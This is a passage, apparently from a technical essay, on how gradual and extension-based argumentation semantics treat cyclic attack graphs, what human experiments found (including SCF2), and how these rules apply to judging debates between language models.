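The product version accounts for the number of undecided attackers. Gabbay applies it to a graph with the same shape as the boardroom dispute. Each of the three arguments in the ring has the value ½, so the bankruptcy proposal, which all three attack, has the value ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8, and the revenue target has the value 7/8. (His paper gives 7/9, evidently a slip.) These values cannot be probabilities of being right, because at most one of the three arguments in the ring can be right, and three probabilities of ½ add up to more than 1.

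### When the scores never settle

Many scoring rules also give each argument a base score, which reflects how credible it is before we consider any attacks. DF-QuAD, which Antonio Rago and colleagues introduced in 2016, is one of these. If there are only attacks, its formula is:

new score = base score × product of (1 − attacker's score) over all attackers

Supporting arguments move the score towards 1. When every base score is 1 and no argument has support, the scoring rule is the product version of Gabbay's equations.

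We now have to find a solution by repeatedly updating the scores, and this can fail. Suppose the museum's sign and website each have a base score of 1. If we update both at once, each becomes 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. At the next update, each becomes 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, so the scores alternate between (1, 1) and (0, 0) forever. The same happens with longer rings and with a single argument that attacks itself.

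One remedy is to move the scores gradually. Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, replaces each update with a differential equation in which a score changes at a rate equal to its updated value minus its current value. For the museum tie:

da/dt = (1 − b) − a and db/dt = (1 − a) − b

Starting from (1, 1), the two scores stay equal and fall towards 0.5, where the rate of change is zero. The ordinary update follows the same process, but its steps are so large that the scores jump from one side of 0.5 to the other.

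The result (0.5, 0.5) depends on the starting point. The two scores always change at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant. Starting from (1, 0.8), they would settle at (0.6, 0.4).

Base scores slightly below 1 remove the alternation, but the final scores are then very sensitive to the exact base scores. If the sign has a base score of 0.99 and the website 0.98, the only solution gives the sign 0.66 and the website 0.33. The sign's final score is about twice the website's because of a 0.01 difference in base scores that nobody could defend.

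### Quadratic energy

Potyka (2018), in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, explains another continuous rule, the quadratic energy model. Let w be an argument's base score, s its current score, and E the sum of its supporters' scores minus the sum of its attackers' scores. The score changes according to:

ds/dt = w − s + (1 − w) · h(E) − w · h(−E)

where h(x) = x²/(1 + x²) if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The term w − s pulls the score back towards its base score. The term with h(E) pushes it towards 1 when support is stronger, and the last term pushes it towards 0 when the attacks are stronger.

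If there are only attacks, an argument's score settles at w/(1 + A²), where w is its base score and A is the sum of its attackers' scores. With base scores of 1, every member of a simple ring of any length has a score of 0.682, the solution of x = 1/(1 + x²). Ordinary updates also settle at this score, because a change in an attacker's score changes its target's score by at most 0.65 times as much.

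Much less is known about cyclic graphs in general. Potyka reported that the equations always have a unique solution over time and that the scores settle if there is no cycle. They also settle in cycles of support, where they can only rise and cannot exceed 1. For cycles of attacks, he argued informally that oscillations must die out. He left the general case open, though he knew of no graph on which the scores fail to settle. The model converged in many of his experiments on 3,000 random graphs.

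Ordinary updates fail to converge on some graphs. In one of Potyka's examples, two arguments with base scores of 0.9 and 0.1 each attack themselves and support the other. Under both DF-QuAD and quadratic energy, the scores end up alternating between two states, while under the continuous versions they settle.

*Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (Mossakowski and Neuhaus, 2018) proves that no rule of this general kind can converge on every graph if it adds up attackers' and supporters' scores. It also gives the first rule that always converges on graphs with both attacks and support.

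Potyka shows that DF-QuAD is guaranteed to converge if we divide the effect of attacks and support by a number larger than the most attackers and supporters any argument has. But this also weakens attacks. If we divide by 2, even completely credible attackers can't reduce a score by more than half.

Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, propose rules whose scores converged on at least 95% of their test graphs but can also alternate forever. They state that one smoothed version always converges if no argument belongs to more than one cycle, however much weight we give to attacks.

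A mutual rebuttal seems to be a counterexample. With one attacker, the new score is roughly the base score minus half the weight times the attacker's score, cut off at 0. With base scores of 1 and a weight of 4, both scores alternate between 1 and 0, and the smoothing changes them by less than 0.01.

Scores can be undefined on cyclic graphs, so many researchers consider only graphs without cycles, as *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (2026) does. DF-QuAD and quadratic energy are nevertheless used in systems that score arguments from language models, including some compared in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026).

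### What a judge can learn from equal scores

The table gives the scores in the four test graphs. Base scores are 1 for rules that use them, and DF-QuAD uses continuous updates.

| Graph | h-categoriser | Nsa | Matt and Toni | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mutual rebuttal | both 0.618 | both 0.618 | both 0.5 | both 0.5 | both 0.682 |
| 2. Three-cycle with a target | all 0.618 | all 0.618 | a, b, c 0.25; d 0.386 | all 0.5 | all 0.682 |
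| 3. Self-attacker with a target | both 0.618 | s 0; t 1 | s 0; t 0.25 | both 0.5 | both 0.682 |
| 4. Tie with an added self-attacker | a, b 0.618; s 0.477 | a, b 0.618; s 0 | a, b 0.5; s 0 | a, b 0.5; s 0.333 | a, b 0.682; s 0.442 |

Under the h-categoriser, two arguments with equal scores face equally strong opposition. This is useful in the museum tie, where neither side has an advantage and the incoherent remark doesn't create one under any of these rules.

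But a judge who sees only two scores of 0.618 cannot tell what kind of conflict produced them, and the sensible response depends on the kind. If the scores belong to two positions that can each be defended, the judge might look for evidence to break the tie. If they belong to two of the three accusers in a ring, none of whom can be defended, the judge might suspend judgement on all three. If they belong to an incoherent remark and its target, the judge might disregard the remark.

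Even without a cycle, accepted and rejected arguments can get nearly the same score. In a long chain of attacks that starts from an unattacked argument, Dung's rules accept the first argument and every second one after it, and reject the others. The h-categoriser gives these arguments scores of 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.6, 0.625, 0.615 and so on, which approach about 0.618.

Applying a cut-off to the scores does not settle which arguments to accept either. Under the h-categoriser, an argument with one attacker always scores at least 0.5, so a judge who accepted everything above 0.5 would accept both the sign and the website. The right cut-off would also depend on the scoring rule. In an example without cycles from Alfano and colleagues, the same claim scores 0.19 under DF-QuAD and 0.37 under quadratic energy.

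## Which verdicts on circular arguments do people find reasonable?

Researchers usually defend a rule with examples such as the museum tie, relying on their own sense of the right verdict. In *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) proposed also testing how other people judge such cases.

Participants rated a claim on a seven-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true". One item had three arguments: (A) Alex's car will halt because its battery is not working; (B) the battery is new today, so it works; and (C) the garage was closed today, so the battery is not new. Confidence in A fell when participants read B, which attacks A, and recovered when they read C, which attacks B. It also recovered when two arguments that attacked each other both attacked B. Preferred semantics accepts A in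 that case too, while grounded semantics leaves it undecided.

The participants may not have had these graphs in mind. Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, showed the same items to 27 students and 14 researchers in formal argumentation. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the researchers read the supposedly one-way attacks as one-way. Most took them to be mutual. If A and B attack each other, and so do B and C, then {B} is a preferred extension alongside {A, C}, and A is no longer sceptically accepted.

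### A ring of three scientific sources

Cramer and Guillaume then ran their own experiment with 130 students in Luxembourg, using argument sets that people in the pilot studies had mostly read as intended. Each student judged one set of three to five arguments about news reports, scientific publications or a calculation tool. The students were asked to accept an argument unless the other arguments gave a reason to reject it. They first answered alone, then agreed on an answer in a group with two to four other students, and finally answered alone again. The results cover only the final answers.

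To compare these answers with a semantics that gives several extensions, Cramer and Guillaume count an argument as accepted if every extension contains it, rejected if every extension attacks it, and undecided otherwise.

The experiment used three graphs:

- 45 students judged a chain in which C attacks B and B attacks A. Most accepted A and C and rejected B, as all the standard rules do.
- 60 students judged a graph with an even cycle. C and D attack each other and both attack B, which attacks A. The dispute about the man next door has the same shape.
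- 25 students judged a graph with an odd cycle. C, D and E attack one another in a ring and all attack B, which attacks A. The boardroom dispute has the same shape.

In the graph with the even cycle, preferred semantics and CF2 accept A and reject B, while grounded semantics leaves both undecided. Preferred semantics and CF2 matched 100% of the answers about A and B for the scientific set, 97.5% for the mathematical set and 67.5% for the news set. Grounded semantics matched 0%, 2.5% and 27.5%. In the news set, students judged the claim that Donald Trump had shot a lion, and Cramer and Guillaume suspect that some rejected it simply because they found it implausible.

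In the graph with the odd cycle, CF2 accepts A and rejects B, while grounded and preferred semantics leave both undecided. CF2 matched 56% of the answers, and the other two semantics matched 12%. The remaining 32% matched none of the three. The only explanation Cramer and Guillaume could offer is that A cited an encyclopedia from 1962, while the other arguments cited publications from 2003 to 2008.

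They report the difference as highly significant, but all 25 students came from five discussion groups. People who have just agreed on an answer tend to repeat it, so these answers provide much less independent evidence than the same number from people who hadn't discussed them.

*Reasoning on conflicting information* (Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues, 2022) analyses the experiment in more detail. It adds that the students mostly drew the attacks between the arguments as the theory predicts. It covers the same 130 people, so it does not count as a replication.

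### Twelve graphs on a treasure island

In *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, Cramer and Guillaume (2019) invented an island with several buried treasures to keep world knowledge from affecting the answers. Each argument is one islander's testimony about where to dig, and each attack is a claim that another islander is not trustworthy. The 61 students saw the text next to a drawing of the graph and were told to trust an islander unless there was good reason not to. As before, they answered alone, discussed the arguments (usually in groups of three), and answered alone again.

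The twelve graphs contained 60 arguments in total, and each student judged six graphs. The table shows how often the final answers matched each rule.

| Rule | All 61 students | 49 coherent students | 27 coherent students who departed from grounded semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF2 | 75.5% | 82.2% | 79.8% |
| Grounded | 75.0% | 82.8% | 73.1% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 75.2% | 73.7% |
| Stage2 | 68.4% | 74.2% | 74.9% |
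| Semi-stable | 62.8% | 68.1% | 65.8% |
| Stage | 62.8% | 67.1% | 67.0% |

CF2 and grounded semantics did significantly better than the others but did not differ significantly from each other, which is not very surprising, since they disagree on only six of the 60 arguments. Grounded semantics leaves 48 arguments undecided, so a student who ticked "undecided" at every sign of doubt would match both semantics very well. The worked examples may have encouraged this. One of them showed two islanders accusing each other and gave "undecided" as the right answer for both. Cramer and Guillaume reply that the examples favoured no semantics, since all six agree on them. That is true, but students could still have learned from the examples to tick "undecided" whenever they were in doubt.

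The second column leaves out twelve students who often broke basic conditions that all six rules share. One of these conditions is that an argument with an accepted attacker must be rejected. Another is that an argument cannot be accepted while one of its attackers is undecided. Weak admissibility breaks the second condition when it accepts Dan's testimony and suspends judgement on Ben's. A student who reasoned that way would have counted as incoherent, so the experiment provides little evidence about rules like weak admissibility.

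The third column leaves out students who gave no coherent answer that differed from grounded semantics, so the comparison with grounded semantics is unfair. CF2's lead over the other four rules is more informative.

Two of the graphs resemble disputes discussed earlier. In one, Anna accuses Ben, Ben accuses Anna, Carla and Dan, Carla accuses Anna, and Dan accuses Eva. Under preferred, semi-stable, stage and stage2 semantics, Ben's testimony is accepted, so Dan's is rejected and Eva's is accepted. Under CF2, all five testimonies are undecided. *Comparing the cognitive plausibility of abstract argumentation semantics based on empirical studies* (Cramer, 2020) reports that no participants accepted the testimony in Eva's position, while 72% were undecided about it and 28% rejected it.

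In the other graph, a version of the museum tie, two islanders accuse each other, and one of them also accuses a member of a ring of three. Under semi-stable and stage semantics, the ring breaks the tie. Preferred and semi-stable semantics make different predictions only on this graph, so it accounts for the whole 5.6-point gap between 68.4% and 62.8%. The graph's five arguments, out of 60, could hardly have produced a gap of more than eight points, so most students must have left the tie unbroken.

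The experiment also included the 2018 graph with the even cycle. Cramer reports that 83% accepted A in 2018, but only 55% did on the island. Cramer and Guillaume think the harder task led more people to choose "undecided" whenever they had doubts. On this graph, however, undecided answers rose only from 15% to 24%, while rejections rose from 2% to 21%.

The wording may explain part of the difference. In the 2018 scientific set, A is the claim that a specimen is an enzyme, and B is the claim that it is not. C and D both contradict B, but according to one the specimen is an active enzyme, and according to the other it is an inactive one. Both support A by implying that the specimen is an enzyme, so readers could accept A for that reason, although the graph shows only attacks. The island testimonies contain no such support.

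### SCF2

Cramer and Guillaume concluded that a better predictor would behave like CF2 in most cases but treat even cycles of six or more as preferred semantics does. SCF2 does this. Cramer and van der Torre (2023), in *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments*, set out the procedure:

1. Delete all self-attacking arguments.
2. Work through the strongly connected components in order, as in CF2.
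3. From each component, choose a conflict-free set that meets an extra condition. If neither an argument nor any of its attackers lies on an odd cycle, and the set contains none of its attackers, then the set must contain the argument. Among the sets that meet this condition, choose one that is not part of a larger one.

Every finite graph has at least one SCF2 extension. On the four test graphs, SCF2 gives the same extensions as CF2.

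The two rules differ on a graph from the island experiment. In this version of the ring of six, witnesses 1 and 2 also accuse Dan, and Dan now accuses Eva. Under CF2, we can choose {3, 6} and so accept Dan's testimony and reject Eva's. Every other choice includes witness 1 or 2, so we reject Dan's testimony and accept Eva's. Because the verdicts depend on the choice, Dan and Eva are both undecided.

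SCF2 does not allow {3, 6}. Witness 2's only accuser, witness 1, is not in the set. There are no odd cycles, so the extra condition requires us to add witness 2, but witness 2 accuses witness 3, who is already in the set. The other pairs that CF2 allows, {1, 4} and {2, 5}, fail in the same way. This leaves {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}, so we always reject Dan's testimony and accept Eva's.

Of the students in the table's last column who judged this graph, 33% agreed with CF2 and 60% agreed with SCF2, preferred, semi-stable and stage2 semantics. The column covers 27 students, but each saw only half of the graphs, so these percentages are probably based on about half of the 27.

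Cramer and van der Torre also designed SCF2 to meet three formal requirements. The first is directionality, and the second applies the extra condition in the third step to whole extensions. The third is that deleting an argument attacked by every extension must not change the extensions. They justify the third by arguing that nobody would bring up an argument that every party to the debate rejects.

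Preferred semantics fails this last requirement when Ben retaliates against Anna. Its only extension is {b}, which attacks Carla's testimony. If we delete Carla's testimony, Anna and Ben are tied. SCF2 meets the requirement because it gives {a}, {b} and {c}, so no testimony is rejected in every extension.

The reason for the requirement is not very convincing here. Someone who wants to discredit Anna has good reason to mention Carla's accusation, since only Ben contradicts Carla. If Anna's supporters have already rejected Ben's testimony, they have no reply. The requirement is easier to defend for self-attacking arguments, because nobody can uphold them.

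SCF2 starts from the rule that any maximal conflict-free set may be chosen and changes it in three ways: it deletes self-attackers, works through the components in order and adds the extra condition. Cramer and van der Torre tried every combination of these changes and found that only all three together meet the three requirements. Each change is therefore needed within this family of rules, but a rule built differently might also meet the requirements.

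### Should people's judgements decide?

The evidence for SCF2 over CF2 is weak, since their predictions differ for only two of the 60 island arguments. In their 2019 report, Cramer and van der Torre call the findings preliminary and say that SCF2's lead over CF2 and grounded semantics is not significant. They designed SCF2 after seeing the results, so its success on the ring of six is not an independent test, although they later point out that the experiment could not have been tailored to SCF2 because it did not exist yet.

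None of the graphs contained a self-attacking argument either, so the experiments neither support deleting self-attackers nor show how people would judge Tom's cost estimate.

Even a large experiment would have to show that people were judging the intended graph. For their 2018 study, Cramer and Guillaume selected argument sets in which students in the pilot study had judged the arguments as intended in 77% of cases. Some of the remaining answers may be correct for a different graph.

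A more basic objection is that people reason badly. In a well-known task by the psychologist Peter Wason, most people fail to correctly check whether a rule of the form "if p then q" holds, but this is hardly a reason to revise logic. Guillaume and colleagues reply that formal argumentation differs because it has "multiple competing norms" rather than a single standard of correct reasoning. Rahwan and colleagues similarly present their method as a complement to intuition where rules disagree.

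Cramer and Guillaume also used group discussion because groups do better than individuals on Wason's task. Unlike Wason's task, a ring of accusations has no known answer, so we cannot tell whether discussion improves people's answers or only makes them more alike.

Agreement with human judgement can also conflict with other requirements. Cramer and Guillaume note that CF2 and similar rules can violate closure, the requirement that we accept whatever strictly follows from the conclusions we accept, and they leave this problem for future research. But if someone accepts two claims and rejects what plainly follows from them, it seems better to correct the person than to adjust the rule.

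Cramer and van der Torre ask only which semantics matches what people consider a rational judgement, and they accept that the right choice depends on the application. A mediator whose verdict both sides have to accept may want a semantics that matches people's judgements, even if another would be more accurate.

The data are also useful when the case for a rule rests on intuition, as with Baroni and Giacomin's view that the length of a ring should not matter. Three of the island graphs have rings of three, four and five in which two neighbours accuse the same outsider. CF2 leaves the outsider undecided when the ring has three or five members and rejects him when it has four. Cramer and van der Torre report that most of the 27 students answered in line with CF2 on every graph except the ring of six, so they did not treat all these rings alike. Only an even ring lets us choose exactly one of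 every two neighbours, which is a better reason for treating the rings differently than the number of students who did so.

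## Can these rules be applied to debates between language models?

To judge a debate between language models by these rules, a program needs an attack graph of the debate and enough time to evaluate it. Getting the graph right is harder than finding the time. Some of the rules are very slow in the worst case, but most debates are small enough that this doesn't matter.

### How much computation do the rules need?

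The table gives the complexity of deciding whether an argument is in at least one extension (credulous acceptance) or in all of them (sceptical acceptance).

| Semantics | Credulous | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P | P |
| Preferred | NP | Π₂ᵖ |
| Stable | NP | coNP |
| Semi-stable | Σ₂ᵖ | Π₂ᵖ |
| Stage | Σ₂ᵖ | Π₂ᵖ |
| Ideal | Θ₂ᵖ | Θ₂ᵖ |
| CF2 | NP | coNP |
| Stage2 | Σ₂ᵖ | Π₂ᵖ |
| Weak admissibility (weakly preferred extensions) | PSPACE | PSPACE |
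| Tenability | at most PSPACE | at most PSPACE |

The classes mean roughly the following:

- P contains problems that a program can solve in a time that grows moderately with the size of the graph.
- In NP, every "yes" has a proof that we can check quickly, such as an admissible set that contains the argument. In coNP, every "no" has one, such as a stable extension that leaves the argument out.
- Θ₂ᵖ allows a quick calculation that can ask many NP questions, as long as no question depends on the answer to another.
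- Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there an X such that for every Y ...?", and Π₂ᵖ contains those that begin with "for every X".
- PSPACE contains everything a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves.

Yannis Dimopoulos and Alberto Torres proved in 1996 that credulous acceptance is NP-complete for preferred and stable semantics. Dunne and Bench-Capon determined the complexity of sceptical preferred acceptance in 2002, and Wolfgang Dvořák and Stefan Woltran did the same for semi-stable and stage semantics in 2010. In 2021, Dvořák, Markus Ulbricht and Woltran showed that weak admissibility is PSPACE-complete. Its definition is recursive, so answering a single question can require checking a long alternation of "there is" and "for every" conditions.

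The entry for tenability is an upper limit that follows from the rules of the game. The opponent has to add a new argument on every turn, because the proponent has just answered all earlier attacks. The game therefore lasts at most as many rounds as there are arguments, so a program can search every way of playing it with limited memory.

These classes describe how the work grows with the number of arguments, but a debate may have only a few dozen. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models negotiate software requirements. Its graphs have about 20 arguments on average, and its solver takes less than a second on graphs with fewer than 30. Twenty arguments form only about a million sets, so a program could check them all. Weak admissibility is harder, but a program can tabulate every set in every smaller graph that the recursion might reach. For 20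 arguments, this takes at most 3²⁰ entries, or about 3.5 billion, which is slow but possible.

Calls to language models take much longer than the evaluation. ArgRE takes about 140 seconds per run, compared with 55 seconds for a version without argumentation, mainly because a model has to extract the arguments and attacks. A method that scores every ordered pair of arguments separately needs 380 judgements for 20 arguments and 1,560 for 40.

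### Can a language model evaluate the graph itself?

In *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained language models to compute extensions. They fine-tuned Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 on 60,000 random graphs with 6 to 25 arguments and tested them on another 2,000. The models had to find the grounded labelling of a graph or, starting from that labelling, all its complete labellings. Models trained on worked solutions generalised better than models trained only on questions and answers. Step-by-step prompting without fine-tuning did not solve the problems effectively.

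The worked solutions give a full method only for the grounded labelling. For the other complete labellings, they show a candidate and a check of it, but not how to find it. Cycles matter in this part of the task, since a graph without cycles has no other complete labellings. Both models date from 2024, so current models may do better, but a solver would still be faster and exact.

Han and colleagues compared a language model with a formal calculation, DF-QuAD, at predicting outcomes such as whether the side in favour won. Both used the same graphs, built from six collections of human debates. DF-QuAD was right in 78.4% of cases, and the language model, given the graph, the strengths and the weights, was right in 75.1%. The model ran with its reasoning mode switched off, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The graphs were also trees, so the comparison doesn't show how either method handles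 cycles.

A judge model often sees only the transcript. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, models read debates in dialogue form and ranked the arguments. Their rankings agreed moderately with the scores that QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, computes from the argument graph. Agreement fell when the debates were longer or out of order. QuAD requires a graph without cycles, so this study does not cover cycles either.

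*GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) reports less success with direct ranking. The study used 300 collections of arguments written by language models. Some were independent arguments on one motion, and others were debates with alternating turns. Six judge models ranked the arguments, and their rankings had almost no correlation with their own scores for how strongly the other arguments attacked each one.

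The judges also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, their average agreement was 0.34 for the independent arguments and 0.31 for the debates. Misra and colleagues then told the judges to rank arguments by how well the rest of the debate answers the attacks on them. Agreement rose slightly, to 0.39, for the independent arguments but fell to 0.06 for the debates.

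### Systems that prevent cycles

The simplest way to deal with cycles is to define attacks so that none can form. In ArgRE, five agents each represent one concern, such as safety or efficiency, and negotiate in pairs. A critique attacks a proposal. A revised proposal, called a refinement, attacks both the earlier version and the critique it answers. Every attack therefore points to an earlier contribution, as in the graphs of parliamentary debates. Grounded and preferred semantics gave the same result in every run, as they must without cycles.

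Han and colleagues also rule out attack cycles, using credibility scores. Their system, Qlt-Arg, checks claims against retrieved evidence and treats each piece of evidence as an argument. One model finds contradictory pairs, and another scores each item's credibility. In each pair, the more credible item attacks the less credible one. Credibility therefore falls at each step along a chain of attacks, so the chain can never return to its starting point.

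One test question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but according to the body of the same report, vomiting caused the tear. The body text scored 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the body text attacked the headline.

A final model then receives all the evidence, the credibility scores and a list of the items in the grounded extension. On one dataset, it was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 78.2% when it received only the evidence. The credibility scores alone gave 78.5% and the list alone gave 76.7%, so the list helped only in combination with the scores.

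In Qlt-Arg, items with equal scores do not attack each other, so two contradictory items can both be in the grounded extension if nothing else attacks them. The final model still receives both texts and may detect the contradiction. However, one version of the system uses the model without annotations whenever the grounded extension contains all the evidence. If the only contradictions were between equally credible items, this version would treat the evidence as if it contained no conflict. With ten items of evidence, the extension contained all of them in 73%, 82% and 93.5% of cases on the three datasets, but these figures do not show how many cases involved ties.

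We could instead make contradictory items with equal scores attack each other. No item would then attack one with a higher score, so all the items in a cycle would have the same score and all its attacks would be mutual. By Zhang and Liu's condition, preferred and stable extensions would still agree, and grounded semantics would leave two tied items undecided if nothing else attacked them. Near-ties would remain a problem, because an item scoring 0.51 would defeat one scoring 0.50 as completely as 0.9 defeats 0.1.

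### Systems that let cycles in

ArgRE also has an optional round in which agents from different pairs criticise each other's accepted proposals when both proposals need the same resource. This adds one or two mutual attacks per case. The attacks are mutual, and so form a cycle, only if each agent's criticism shares a node with that agent's proposal. If each criticism had its own node, it would attack the other agent's proposal and nothing would attack it in return.

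Cheng and colleagues measure cyclicity as the share of arguments that lie on a cycle with other arguments. The extra round raises this share from 0 to an average of 0.25 across five case studies. Grounded and preferred semantics then give different results.

| | No extra round | Extra round, grounded | Extra round, preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted arguments | 12.4 | 9.6 | 13.4 |
| Compliance | 84.7% | 78.3% | 86.2% |

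Compliance is the share of relevant clauses in technical standards that a language model judges to be satisfied by at least one accepted requirement. In the case study on a self-driving car, the efficiency agent's design for fast processing conflicted with the sustainability agent's limit on power. Grounded semantics accepted neither and left the conflict for a human to review. Preferred semantics kept the fast design and deferred the power limit.

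The direction of these differences makes sense, because every preferred extension contains the grounded one. But the numbers are inconsistent. With the extra round, the graphs average 21.8 arguments and 10.6 attacks, so on average at least 11.2 arguments have no attacker. The grounded extension must contain all of these, but its reported average size is 9.6. The same problem occurs in each of the five case studies. Cheng and colleagues also leave statistical tests of this comparison to future work, so the sizes of the effects are doubtful.

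When there are several preferred extensions, ArgRE can select the one with the highest total argument weight. In four of the five case studies all the weights were equal, so this rule would select the extension with the most arguments. An agent could then win a tie by making more arguments.

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Rashomon Memory*, do not force a choice. Their system keeps three separate records of a company's dealings with a client, one each for relationship strategy, risk management and financial planning. When a user asks a question, a language model proposes an answer from each point of view and may attack the other proposals as misleading. The system then computes the grounded extension:

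- If it contains several proposals, the system combines them.
- If it contains one proposal, the system presents that one.
- If it is empty, the system presents all the proposals and explains the conflict.

The four test questions produced zero, two, three and six attacks. The six attacks came from a question about how to prepare for a quarterly review, where each of the three proposals attacked the other two. The grounded extension was empty, and each proposal formed a preferred extension by itself. The system's answer was therefore that the three approaches conflict and that the choice depends on the team's priorities. This seems sensible, but Sadowski and Chudziak have not tested whether such answers help people decide, and they do not claim that the system works better than simpler ones.

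Their three cases do not handle every situation correctly. If the proposals attacked one another in a one-way ring, the grounded extension would also be empty, but no proposal could defend itself. The system would still present the three as equally legitimate. If two proposals attacked each other and the third was not involved, the grounded extension would contain only the third, which the system would present as the winner. The user might never learn that the other two are in an unresolved dispute. Neither situation came up in the four questions. The system could recognise both by checking which proposals are undecided and whether any of them belongs to a preferred extension.

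### Scoring graphs full of cycles

GRASP, the method that Misra and colleagues propose as an alternative to direct ranking, has no special rule for cycles. A judge model scores every ordered pair of arguments from 0 to 1 for how strongly the first attacks the second. The method then updates all the arguments' scores repeatedly:

new score = (1 + β × total strength of defenders) / (1 + α × total strength of attackers)

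A defender is an argument that attacks an attacker. The totals depend on the arguments' current scores and the weights of the attacks. All scores start at 1, and each step moves them 90% of the way to their new values.

Misra and colleagues prove that the scores converge to a unique solution if α and β are small enough. With α = 1, which they use in their experiments, the proof covers only graphs where the attacks on any one argument add up to at most 0.25, a limit that a single strong attack exceeds. The scores may still converge outside this range, and they did on all the synthetic test graphs. But the basic patterns in that test contain no cycles, so it provides little evidence about circular debates. In one real example with many mutual attacks, some arguments moved by up to 18 places before the ranking settled.

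We can apply the formula to the four test graphs with the experimental values α = 1 and β = 0.6 and a weight of 1 for every attack. Every argument in a simple ring scores 0.820, whatever the length of the ring. Dan's testimony also scores 0.820. If we allow self-attacks, so do Tom's cost estimate and the self-defeating remark about the meeting. Like the h-categoriser, GRASP does not distinguish odd rings from even ones.

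In the museum tie, the sign and the website each score 0.820, but the self-defeating remark scores 0.925. The website attacks the remark, and the remark attacks itself, so the formula counts the website as both an attacker and a defender of the remark. It also counts the remark as its own defender. Misra and colleagues avoid this result by excluding self-attacks from their synthetic graphs.

GRASP makes judges agree much more, with average agreement of at least 0.62 for both independent arguments and debates. One reason is that the rankings depend mainly on the total weight of attacks against each argument, with a correlation of about −0.96, close to a perfect reverse ordering. Defence and cycles therefore have little influence on the ranking in practice.

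### What happens when the graph is wrong?

A single attack can change the verdict even in a graph without cycles. ArgRE's main example concerns how long a self-driving car may take to combine its sensor data:

1. The safety agent proposes a limit of 500 milliseconds (a₁).
2. The efficiency agent objects that the car has only 30 (a₂).
3. The safety agent revises the proposal (a₃), and the efficiency agent objects again (a₄).
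4. The safety agent makes a final proposal (a₅), and the efficiency agent accepts it (a₆).

Nothing attacks a₅ or a₆, so we accept both. We reject a₃ and a₄, which a₅ attacks, and a₂, which a₆ attacks. The only attackers of a₁ are a₂ and a₃, so we must also accept a₁, the original limit that both agents have abandoned. Cheng and colleagues defend accepting a₁ as a record of the safety agent's original intention, although elsewhere they list {a₅, a₆} as the accepted set. The problem arises because each revision attacks only the version before it. If a₅ also attacked a₁, the old limit would stay rejected.

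The attack from a₆ on a₂ does not follow from ArgRE's fixed rules and has to come from a language model. Without this attack, we would accept the objection a₂ and reject a₁.

Errors can be more misleading in a cycle, because losing one attack can turn an undecided dispute into a complete verdict. Suppose a model misses one of the accusations in the ring of Anna, Ben and Carla, where Ben also accuses Dan:

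- If it misses Carla's accusation against Anna, Dung's rules accept Anna, Carla and Dan.
- If it misses Anna's accusation against Ben, they accept Anna and Ben.
- If it misses Ben's accusation against Carla, they accept Ben and Carla.

All three verdicts leave nothing undecided, so the judge would have no warning that something is missing.

An invented attack can have the opposite effect. When a user of Rashomon Memory asked about the company's risk exposure, the risk proposal attacked both others, and the financial proposal attacked the relationship proposal. The system selected the risk proposal. If the model had invented an attack from the relationship proposal on the risk proposal, every proposal would have had an attacker, and the system would have reported an unresolved conflict. The resulting graph would match the ring of three witnesses in which Ben retaliates against Anna, and preferred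 and ideal semantics would still select the risk proposal.

Longer cycles are more likely to contain an error. If a model finds each real attack with a probability of 80%, and its errors are independent, it finds every attack in a ring of three about 51% of the time and in a ring of six about 26% of the time. The chance of an invented attack also grows with the number of real ones. If the model wrongly adds a return attack to one in ten one-way attacks, a graph with nine one-way attacks, about the average for ArgRE, has a 61% chance of containing at least one false mutual attack.

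Misra and colleagues tested how accurately models identify attacks between arguments, using 152 pairs from a debating site whose editors had matched each point with a counterpoint. Models gave the matching counterpoint an average attack score of 0.76, compared with 0.38 for other arguments on the page. The matching counterpoint had the highest score for only 23% of the points and was among the top five for 67%. These results probably understate the models' accuracy, because some of the other arguments may also be attacks that the editors did not pair.

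For cycles, we would also need to know whether the models recognise the direction of an attack. The test compares different attackers of the same point, so a model could do well on it while wrongly scoring every attack as mutual. Cramer and Guillaume found that people have trouble with direction.

Different judge models can also produce very different graphs of the same debate. In one debate about technology monopolies, some judges gave a positive attack score to about 95–98% of the ordered pairs, and others to about 50–65%. To apply Dung's rules, we would have to choose a cut-off and ignore attacks that score below it. The judges' scores often followed a similar pattern, but their graphs still differed visibly at a cut-off of 0.6.

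The confidence cut-off can determine whether there are any cycles. ArgRE has an optional step in which a model detects conflicts between separate negotiations and assigns each a confidence score. Cheng and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.85 in their main experiments, and at that level the step added no attacks. At 0.50 it added 18 attacks in the self-driving case, and 32% of the arguments then lay on cycles. Cheng and colleagues checked a sample of the attacks that came from fixed rules, but did not report how many of these 18 were genuine.

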